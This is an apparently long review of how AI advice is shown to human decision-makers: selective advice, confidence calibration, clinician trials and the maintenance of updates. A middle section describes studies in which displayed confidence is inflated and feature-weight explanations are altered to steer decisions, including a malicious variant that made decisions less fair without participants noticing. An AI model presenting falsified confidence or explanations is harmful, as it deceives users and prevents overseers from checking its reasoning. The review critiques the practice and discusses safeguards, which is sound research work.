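
The simplest way to personalise help is to let people request it, but those who need it may not ask. In the data that Buçinca and colleagues used for training, people high in need for cognition opened the help 52% of the time when it was behind a button. Those low in need for cognition opened it 21% of the time, so for them the button was often the same as no help. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) also found that when people had to take an extra step to get an AI's advice on a forecast, some never tried, and others tried but failed to get it.

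Second opinions may work better when people choose whether to see them. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people used an AI to judge whether film reviews were positive. Always showing a second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, partly because the second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right. When people could choose whether to see one, those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. This benefit appeared only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask may differ from those who don't, so making everyone ask might not have the same effect.

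### Changing how sure people feel

The systems described so far take people's self-confidence as given. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing it, making people less sure of themselves when the AI is right and more sure when it is wrong.

In one study, 121 people predicted whether companies' shares would rise or fall, using short summaries of the companies' calls with investors. Each person made 20 predictions and could revise them after seeing the AI's. When the AI's prediction differed from their own, people with low confidence adopted it 42.3% of the time, compared with 23.2% for people with high confidence.

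| When the AI disagreed | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 20.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers say that perfect control over self-confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%, but this figure is the relative rise in acceptance of correct advice, from 27.9% to 41.2%, not a change in team accuracy. Suppose people and the AI disagree on half of all cases, the AI is right in half of those, and people are confident in half of their decisions both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Making people less confident when the AI is right and more confident when it is wrong would then raise team accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. This would require knowing when the AI is right, and a designer who knew that could correct the AI's errors directly.

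The estimate also assumes that confidence causes the difference in acceptance. People may feel unsure because they know little about a company, and raising their confidence would not give them that knowledge. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which people who overestimated their own performance under-relied on an accurate AI, so raising confidence in the wrong cases could do harm.

Designers may not be able to control confidence well enough anyway. The best model predicted whether confidence was high or low with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers split the data at random, so the model had probably been trained on other decisions by many of the people it was tested on.

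They also rewrote each summary to sound positive, neutral or negative without changing the facts. People were more confident after positive or negative versions than after neutral ones, but the strength of the tone accounted for only about 5% of the variation in confidence. Changing the tone could also change people's predictions, since a more positive summary may make them expect the shares to rise.

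### Silence, new users and unequal help

People who expect a warning when they are wrong may take silence as approval. Noti and Chen's policy gave no advice in 63% of cases, and by the calculation above, the algorithm was more accurate than the person in about a fifth of those. Silence couldn't change people's answers in that experiment because they were already final. But a doctor who can still order another test might skip it if they take silence as approval. The screen should distinguish "the AI agrees" from "no advice shown", and the designer should check whether people make more errors in cases without advice as they get used to the system.

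The system has little data on new users. If a user is 70% accurate with one kind of help and 80% accurate with another, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 290 decisions with each. At 20 decisions a day, that is 29 working days, and the user's skill may change in the meantime. A designer can instead start everyone on the help that works best on average and use a few probe questions to make broad adjustments. In a hospital, the probes should be past cases, so that doctors don't see deliberately wrong advice about a patient they are treating.

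Selective advice can also help some groups more than others. In the pretrial experiment, people were more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Noti and Chen combined these two gaps into one measure of disparity, which was 0.094 when people had no advice, 0.145 with the learned policy and 0.152 with constant advice. The algorithm's disparity was even higher, although it did not use race as an input. The learned policy made people more accurate but increased the disparity compared with no advice. A designer should compare error rates across groups both with and without the AI, because comparing selective advice only with constant advice would have hidden this increase.

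### Accuracy now and skill later

Help that improves people's decisions now may leave them less able to decide alone. When Buçinca and colleagues trained their system to help people learn, it often showed people low in need for cognition the explanation without the recommendation, so that they had to work out the answer. In the first experiment, these people did better on later unaided questions than those whose system was trained for accuracy, but no better than those who had always seen both the recommendation and the explanation. The second experiment, with three times as many participants, found no significant difference in learning between the systems. People high in need for cognition learned about as much with each system.

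The second experiment also tested a version that always showed the explanation alone. People low in need for cognition learned more from it than from recommendations with explanations, but they also followed more wrong advice. They could do both because the explanations were factually correct even when the AI was wrong. Someone could learn that running is intense exercise and still choose it for a person who wanted to become more flexible.

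A system trained with equal weight on accuracy and learning did not differ significantly from the specialised systems on either goal. That is encouraging, but the test of learning had only nine questions, so it could have missed a real loss of skill.

How much immediate accuracy to give up depends on how long people will use what they learn. Suppose a training policy causes 10 extra errors over a user's first 200 cases, and afterwards the user makes two fewer errors per 100 cases. The user needs another 500 cases to make up for the early errors, so the policy may be worthwhile for a trainee but not for someone on a short contract.

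Constant advice can also make people's judgements more like the AI's. In the pretrial experiment, people without advice rated a defendant's risk as zero in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave a rating of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. With the learned policy, people gave a rating of zero in 11.0% of cases.

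During the session, people with the learned policy also matched or beat the algorithm more often with their first estimates, so the system gave them less advice. But these estimates became only slightly more accurate about what defendants really did. The participants never learned the outcomes, so they had only the algorithm to guide them.

A designer who wants people to keep skills that the AI lacks should occasionally give them cases without advice and tell them the correct answers afterwards. Their results on these cases would also show whether their unaided skill was declining, which an experiment lasting less than an hour is too short to detect.

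## Changing displayed confidence and explanations to steer decisions

Choosing when and how to show advice leaves the AI's output unchanged, but designers can also alter the confidence figure or the explanation. They use a behaviour model to find the version most likely to lead people to a good decision. The recommendation stays the same, but the displayed confidence may no longer match how sure the AI was, and the explanation may no longer describe what the recommendation depended on.

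### Displaying more confidence than the AI has

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a US city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in an online comment, and judging whether someone had a high income. Each question had two possible answers, and people marked theirs on a sliding scale with certainty at each end and no idea in the middle. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move their own. The "AI" answer was the average of earlier participants' answers, so it tended to show less confidence on hard questions.

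The researchers fitted a behaviour model to the responses of 246 people, then used it to find the best values of α and β in this rule:

*displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × A + β)))*

*A* is the log-odds of the AI's own confidence *c* in its answer, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)). If α is 1 and β is 0, people see the AI's own confidence. If both are 1, a confidence of 60% is shown as 80%, and 90% is shown as 96%. The rule never changes which answer the AI recommends. The fitted version had a large β, so the displayed confidence was fairly high even when the AI's own confidence was low.

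The researchers then recruited 50 new people per task in the United States and randomly showed each either the original or the altered confidence. The altered confidence raised final accuracy on nearly every task. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in the UK, the altered confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain was statistically significant for the two countries combined.

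Much of this gain probably came from persuasion. The gain was largest where the advice was far more accurate than people alone, as with paintings (90% versus 64%). In another test with paintings, showing the same high confidence on every question worked about as well as the fitted rule, although it gave people no clue when to doubt the advice. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate, so the altered display may have partly corrected an understatement of the AI's accuracy on paintings.

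The accuracy formula implies that more persuasive advice helps only if the AI is accurate enough, and an experiment with a weaker AI found that overstating its confidence made its advice less helpful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities with help from an AI that was 70% accurate, only slightly better than people alone. Its advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its displayed confidence also averaged 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it averaged 80% and 6.5 points when it averaged 60%. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence.

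Other researchers have adjusted confidence using general psychology instead of a model fitted to the task. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the formula they used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%, so their system displayed 90% when the real chance was about 79%. In tests with 150 people on rain forecasts and 175 on loans, people's decisions tracked the predictions more closely than when they saw the real probabilities, though their stated trust did not change. This result measures agreement with the predictions and doesn't show that people decided better.

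The best display also depends on its purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with a 94% accurate AI that displayed cautious probabilities, probabilities that matched its accuracy, or no probabilities. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious version were better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. All three groups improved about equally at classifying the cells. A designer might therefore raise a good AI's displayed confidence to get people to follow it, but lower it to teach them caution.

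### Adjusting confidence without misreporting it

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, 60% of patients with a displayed risk of 60% should have the disease. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even a perfectly calibrated figure can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions. The figure is right on average but can be wrong for the cases where the user holds a particular opinion.

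Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients and wants to treat those who are more likely than not to be ill.

| Displayed risk | Doctor doubts disease | Doctor suspects disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 of 50 ill | 35 of 50 ill | 40 of 100 ill |
| 60% | 40 of 50 ill | 20 of 50 ill | 60 of 100 ill |

Both figures are calibrated. But among the patients she suspects are ill, the doctor should treat those with a displayed risk of 40% and not those with 60%. No sensible doctor would do this, because a higher risk ought to be a stronger reason to treat. If she follows that principle, her best policy is to treat everyone except the patients with a displayed risk of 40% who she doubts are ill. This is the right decision for 140 patients, compared with 150 under the best possible policy.

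The remedy is to ask for the doctor's opinion first, then display the true frequency among patients given that opinion and that AI score. She would see 10%, 70%, 80% or 40%, and if she treated only patients above 50%, she would decide correctly for 150 patients. This method, called multicalibration, adapts the display to the user while keeping every figure true.

The measured benefit so far is small. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which people guessed, with an AI's help, the colour of a card drawn from a pile they could only partly see. Multicalibration increased how often they made the best guess by about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise. The method also needs a first judgement from the person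 and enough past cases for every combination of opinion and score. Because the new figure already reflects the doctor's opinion, she may count that opinion twice if she combines the two again.

### Altering the reasons

Li and Yin altered feature weights instead of confidence. For each case they chose a target decision, then had software adjust the weights until their neural network, described earlier, predicted that the person would probably make that decision. For the helpful version, the target came from a method that combined people's independent judgements with the AI's output and was generally more accurate than either alone.

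The comparison groups saw ordinary feature weights from either LIME or SHAP, two standard methods. LIME fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained, and SHAP divides the AI's output among the features using a rule from game theory.

| Task | AI alone | People shown altered weights | People shown LIME | People shown SHAP | Team accuracy with altered weights |
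|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 77 | 65 | 86 | Significantly higher |
| Reoffending | 62% | 84 | 71 | 89 | Significantly higher |
| Biased text | 79% | 69 | 59 | 60 | Significantly higher |
| Toxic text | 86% | 46 | 85 | 88 | No significant difference |

People who saw ordinary explanations were already more than 80% accurate on toxic text, which left less room to improve. The group with altered weights was also the smallest there, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Li and Yin recruited the comparison groups separately from the people who saw the helpful weights, then adjusted for age, education and other differences. This design gives weaker evidence than assigning everyone at random at the same time.

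The only limit on the alterations was that the weights still had to add up to the AI's recommendation, which leaves room for large changes. Suppose an AI recommends approving a loan, with weights of +0.5 for income, −0.2 for missed payments and +0.1 for years in work. An altered explanation with weights of −0.1, −0.1 and +0.6 would be allowed because the total is still +0.4, even though it presents income as a reason to refuse the loan.

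Li and Yin also showed that someone with bad intentions could use a behaviour model this way. Altered explanations made people's decisions less fair between groups, though not on every measure in every task. Participants generally noticed nothing odd, and they rated the altered explanations, whether helpful or harmful, about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, object that this approach steers people towards an answer without helping them understand the case. They trained a language model to write hints for people judging whether a human or an AI wrote a post, such as advice to look for a certain kind of phrase. A behaviour model fitted to 21,263 decisions scored each hint by how likely it was to lead a person to the right answer. In a randomised test with 693 people,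 estimated accuracy was 63.7% with these hints and 55.1% with the best alternative, which was trained the same way but with decisions simulated by a language model.

These hints describe the post, not the AI's reasons, so a reader can check whether the phrase is there. But their wording can still suggest a verdict. Calling a phrase "neatly balanced" suggests an AI wrote it, while calling the same phrase "informal" suggests a person did. People made their decisions with the hints on screen, so the test doesn't show whether they learned to recognise AI writing or just picked up what the hints implied.

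### The dispute over honesty

Defenders of altered explanations can point out that ordinary ones are also inexact. LIME and SHAP only approximate how an AI works, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but says it is doubtful that they reflect how the models reached those answers. One decision can also have several valid explanations, and Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) warn in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that this lets a provider pick whichever suits it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that explanations should sometimes put what makes sense to the user ahead of an exact account of the model. Users in its study wanted concrete examples linked to care work and showed no interest in how the algorithm worked.

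This argument supports simpler explanations much better than false ones. Researchers can measure how far an approximation departs from the model and try to reduce the error. An altered explanation changes the decision by departing from the model, so reducing the error would weaken the intended effect. The difference is less clear for language models, because developers often train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer plausible explanations to useful ones, but this is a reason to worry about ordinary explanations too.

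The argument that steering improves decisions has some experimental support, but Li and Yin did not compare altered explanations with the honest alternative of showing people the more accurate target decision as the recommendation. Suppose the AI is right on 76 of 100 cases and the target on 80, and they differ on ten cases, with the target right on seven and the AI on three. Altered explanations would be designed to steer people away from the AI's answer on all ten, including the three where it was right, while the screen still recommended that answer. Showing the target openly would give people the same seven corrections and let them see what the system was recommending.

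Critics say that altering an explanation takes away the person's means of checking the AI. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that making explanations plausible is an ethical matter, because people judge the stated reasons by their own prior knowledge, whether or not the model is correct. Altering feature weights may do little practical harm, since people can rarely use them to verify an answer. But feature weights can reveal gross errors, such as the lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Software that moved the highlighting onto the lung would hide that error. Developers looking for faults and applicants challenging a refusal also need the real reasons.

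The designer's target may also be wrong or serve someone else's interests. A lender, for example, could target the most profitable decision instead of the most accurate one. Li and colleagues raise the same worry about confidence figures and call for an industry standard on whether to allow well-meant changes to them. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that altering the displayed confidence can mislead users, and they do not consider their method ready for practical use.

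On this evidence, designers have little reason to falsify feature weights, because they could openly show a better recommendation instead. They have slightly more reason to alter the displayed confidence, since people misread probabilities, but they should first try multicalibration or plainly stating how often the AI is right.

### Safeguards

A designer who alters displays anyway can limit how much the displays change from the original. Li and Yin tested a weak limit, but it failed as a safeguard because the harmful explanations also met it. A stricter rule could forbid changing the direction of any weight or the order of the largest weights. These experiments did not test such a rule, and it might also remove some of the benefit.

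Li and colleagues partly tested disclosure in a second experiment. They told people whether the AI was overconfident, and during practice showed them the right answers and the AI's overall accuracy. With this help, 74% of people using the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and people followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. The AI improved their accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2 points without the help. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, and it didn't test telling people that a designer had changed the figures to help them. Disclosure is still necessary if users are to have any say in whether the figures are changed, but designers would then need to refit the behaviour model.

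The system should also log the AI's original confidence and explanation, the version of the rule that changed them, what the person saw, and the final decision. None of these studies tested whether logs prevent harm, but without logs nobody could reconstruct why a person decided as they did. Users should be able to open the original confidence and explanation from the same screen.

Auditing the explanations is unlikely to be enough. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that tells a rejected woman she needed a higher income and two more years of work, but not that the model would have accepted her if she were a man. In their tests, an outside auditor often could not detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure. So many valid explanations exist that the ordinary variation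 between them hides the selection. They recommend setting the procedure in advance and making every explanation reproducible.

Auditors can instead compare people's decisions across affected groups, with and without the alterations. In Li and Yin's experiment, this kind of comparison revealed unfairness that the participants had not noticed. Auditors need known outcomes and a lot of data to do this. For example, suppose the alterations raise how often people wrongly predict that members of one group will reoffend from 10% to 15%. To detect that rise with 80% power, an auditor would need about 680 decisions under each version of the display, all about members of that group who did not reoffend. The auditor would need more if the same people made many of the decisions.

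## Testing with professionals and maintaining the system

Most of the experiments described so far used online workers or students, who had learned the task minutes earlier and could lose at most a small bonus. Professionals know the work, so they might notice bad advice that a novice would accept. Studies that test this come mainly from medicine. In justice, lending and content review, researchers seem to have relied mostly on members of the public, as Noti and Chen did in their pretrial experiment.

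### Whether explanations expose a biased AI

Feature weights ought to be most useful when the AI has made a gross error. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in JAMA in 2023 and reported by The Hospitalist. The 457 clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Each clinician judged two cases alone and then six with an AI, which was systematically biased in three. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used. When the AI was biased, the marked parts had nothing to do with the illness. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the biased AI.

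| Change from 73.0% accuracy alone | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without the biased AI. The trial was an online survey that tested only one kind of explanation, and clinicians with training in reading these images might have done better.

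Other studies of image explanations also found little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, however, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians handle a mixture of right and wrong recommendations. Some other positive results are inconclusive because the researchers never tested wrong advice, a limitation that *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges.

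Experience gives professionals some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how accurate the radiologists were without one.

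### How radiologists combine an AI's evidence with their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why good advice can fail to help experts. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. They compared each reading with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

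The AI separated ill patients from healthy ones better than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved towards them, reducing the average gap by 18.3%, but their readings were no closer to the specialists' opinion on average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Clinical history brought the readings 4.0% closer to the specialists' opinion, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

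To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist updates the odds that a patient has a condition:

*log odds after advice = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds from own reading*

If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight. The radiologist can also treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when both have used the same features of the X-ray. The best-fitting model included both mistakes.

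These mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction alone would triple the odds, but it rests largely on a shadow she has already counted, so it should raise them by only a fifth, for a chance of 23%. If she treats the prediction as new evidence but gives it half its weight, she multiplies the odds by √3 and gets 30%. If she orders a follow-up whenever the chance is above 25%, the prediction leads her to order one she shouldn't, even though she gave it too little weight.

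Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would make this error larger. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Moehring suggested training AI systems on information that people are not already using. Kong and colleagues' theory of overlapping clues leads to the same remedy, and there is now evidence from professionals that the problem is real.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the AI or a radiologist should decide most cases alone, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If a person has to make every decision, a designer could instead hide the AI's uncertain predictions.

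### What happens when the system withholds advice

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hiding some of an AI's predictions from clinicians. The 259 participants assessed the same three conditions as in the 2023 trial. They first worked through three cases without the AI. On the next six, some saw all of its predictions. For the others, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model was deferring to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

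| | Alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without it treated anyway | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments that wrong advice had caused, but not the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had.

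The cases people handled alone always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones. The system used the known diagnoses to choose which advice to hide. A system in real use wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice. A simulation that assumes people decide as usual when they get no advice would miss the extra untreated patients.

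### Changing the form of the advice

Critical care physicians handled bad advice better in an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The AI recommended fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in patients with sepsis. On 6,928 past patients, it had done better than the original clinicians overall but significantly worse on some kinds of complex cases. The researchers gave 228 physicians up to six complex cases each, with the advice in one of three forms. A panel of five experts rated every possible treatment.

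| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. None of the three forms of advice differed significantly from giving none, though the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

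Most of the physicians' advantage over the recommendations, which Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise, was there without the AI, since unaided physicians also did much better than 31.8%. How physicians used poor advice is more informative. They adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were much more often right than choices further away. A behaviour model that only allows for following or rejecting advice would classify such an adjustment as a rejection and leave out its benefit.

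Professionals can also trust sources too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then answer again after seeing a language model's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the model alone was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so the team did not outperform the model, as complementarity requires.

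Physicians rated whether the citations supported the model's answer. When their initial answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched in 76.9% of cases where they thought the citations supported the model's answer and 34.0% of cases where they didn't. When their initial answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases where they saw support and 23 of 25 where they didn't.

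Everyone saw citations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the citations. A physician who already found the answer plausible may have read the sources more generously, despite an instruction to judge the two separately. Still, putting sources next to an answer is not enough if a source can appear to support a wrong answer, and designers should look for such cases before release.

### No field trial of behaviour-aware AI

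No published field trial appears to have tested behaviour-aware AI with professionals making real decisions. The nearest evidence comes from recorded decisions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests a policy that assigns each X-ray to the AI, a radiologist or both, using readings by 159 of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Recorded readings can't show how radiologists would behave once they knew a policy determined what they saw.

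*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation. Professional content moderators might use the predictions better, but nobody has shown that they do.

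### What differs at work

A radiologist may have private information, such as a note that the patient has no cough, which makes cancer a more likely cause of a shadow than pneumonia. An AI given only the image can't use this. A trial that leaves out the notes will underestimate what the radiologist contributes, and a behaviour model without them will classify some well-founded rejections of the AI's advice as mistakes.

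An AI's accuracy can depend on who collects its input, but researchers usually give everyone the same clean images. In a live ultrasound experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that accuracy measured on curated images may not apply to every user.

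Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions in their experiment wrong. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases and a clinician sees 30 cases a day, the clinician will see about three errors in a five-day week. With errors this rare, long runs of good advice could make clinicians less watchful than participants in a short experiment.

*Workload.* Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while reading speed and patient mortality stayed the same. An increase like this can make a tool worth having even if team accuracy doesn't rise. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) points out that doctors' reliance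 on AI also affects how fast they work, and so how long patients wait.

An online worker who rejects good advice loses a few cents, but a doctor who does so leaves a record that a lawyer could use later. A doctor who follows bad advice may have to explain why they didn't check it. Either worry about liability could change how often doctors follow advice, and their employer's rules on blame could matter as much as the interface.

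*Missing outcomes.* Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only when they already suspect something. Records therefore contain more information about the patients doctors flagged than about those they sent home, so Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of specialists as their standard.

The blood-clot study shows how hard field data can be to interpret without outcomes. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Suppose 10 of every 100 positive findings were wrong. At least 20 of the 30 initial rejections would then have been mistakes, while the 12 later rejections could have included all 10 wrong findings or none of them. The drop could mean that radiologists had learned to use the AI well or that they had stopped checking it.

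### When a better model makes a worse team

Users also have to adjust whenever the developer updates the AI. In the 2019 game described in the first section, a more accurate version lowered workers' scores if it introduced new errors. Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of this risk:

*compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right*

A score of 1 means that the new version introduces no errors. Suppose a doctor uses an AI on 1,000 patients, 400 of them elderly. She has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients, so she accepts its advice on them. She checks its advice on the other 600 and corrects 80% of its errors, without adding any of her own.

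| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 400 elderly patients | 0 | 50 |
| Errors on 600 other patients | 100 | 10 |
| AI accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Errors left after the doctor's checks | 20 | 52 |
| Team accuracy | 98.0% | 94.8% |

If the old version also made the ten remaining errors, the new one is right on 850 of the 900 cases the old one got right, a compatibility of 94.4%.

The compatibility score doesn't reflect where the new errors fall, which affects how much harm they do. If all 50 had fallen among the patients she checks, compatibility and AI accuracy would have been the same, but the team would have made only 12 errors, raising its accuracy to 98.8%. A designer should therefore also calculate compatibility separately for the cases where users tend to follow the advice, which a behaviour model can identify. For the elderly patients in the table, compatibility is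 350 out of 400, or 87.5%.

Ordinary retraining can produce very low compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. For the simpler type of model, the replacement was clearly better at predicting deaths in hospital, but its compatibility with the original was only 0.40. Most real updates change the training data less than this, so they may be more compatible.

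To raise compatibility, the researchers added a penalty to the training error on each case that the old version got right:

*new training error = ordinary error + λ × ordinary error on cases the old version got right*

This is another way of weighting cases. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility meant losing more. A developer who accepts an incompatible update because it is much more accurate should tell users where the new errors are, with examples, before they encounter them at work.

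### A maintenance routine

Published studies offer little guidance on releasing and monitoring these systems, so the routine below follows mainly from the problems already described. A designer can release each new version in stages:

1. Run it in the background on current cases without showing users its advice. Compare its accuracy and compatibility with the old version's, for each type of case and affected group.
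2. Give it to a small, randomly chosen set of users or sites while the others keep the old version. Compare team accuracy, the share of right advice that people follow, and error recovery.
3. Extend it to further sites in random order, so that differences between early and late sites don't pass for effects of the update.

During and after release, the software should record the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the person's first judgement, if the work includes one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends checking both the errors that clinicians corrected and the right answers they abandoned.

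Experts need to review a random sample that includes cases where people agreed with the AI, because reviewing only overrides would miss every case in which people accepted bad advice. They also need to judge each case before seeing what the AI recommended. When errors are rare, the sample has to be large. Estimating an error recovery of about 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 wrong recommendations, even if decisions are independent. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, experts would have to review about 1,920 cases to find that many. A less laborious supplement is to give staff past cases on which the AI is known to be wrong, labelled as exercises, though people may take more care when they know it is a test.

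If how often people follow right or wrong advice differs from the behaviour model's predictions, the designer should refit the model. For users with few or no recorded decisions, *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) recommends starting with a shared model and moving gradually to a personal one as data accumulate.

Refitting the AI matters most if users come to trust it more. Mahmood and colleagues' behaviour-aware AI gave poor advice on everyday objects, which did little harm while people ignored it. If they came to accept more of the advice, as the radiologists in the blood-clot study did, they could make more errors on those cases. If they eventually followed all of it, every case would have the same weight in training, and the best behaviour-aware AI would be a standard one. A designer should keep some users on a standard AI to check whether the behaviour-aware version still does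 better.

The designer should write the stopping rules before release and name someone with the authority to apply them. For example, the rollout could pause if team accuracy falls more than two points below the comparison group's, or if error recovery on the past cases drops below a set level. A pattern of serious harm should stop the rollout immediately, even if it is not yet statistically significant.

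Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the designer tests new data every week at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64% even when nothing has changed. Testing at the 0.25% level keeps that chance at about 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. Returning to the old version can also disrupt users' work, because they may have adapted to the new one by then, so they need the same warning as for any other update.

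### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

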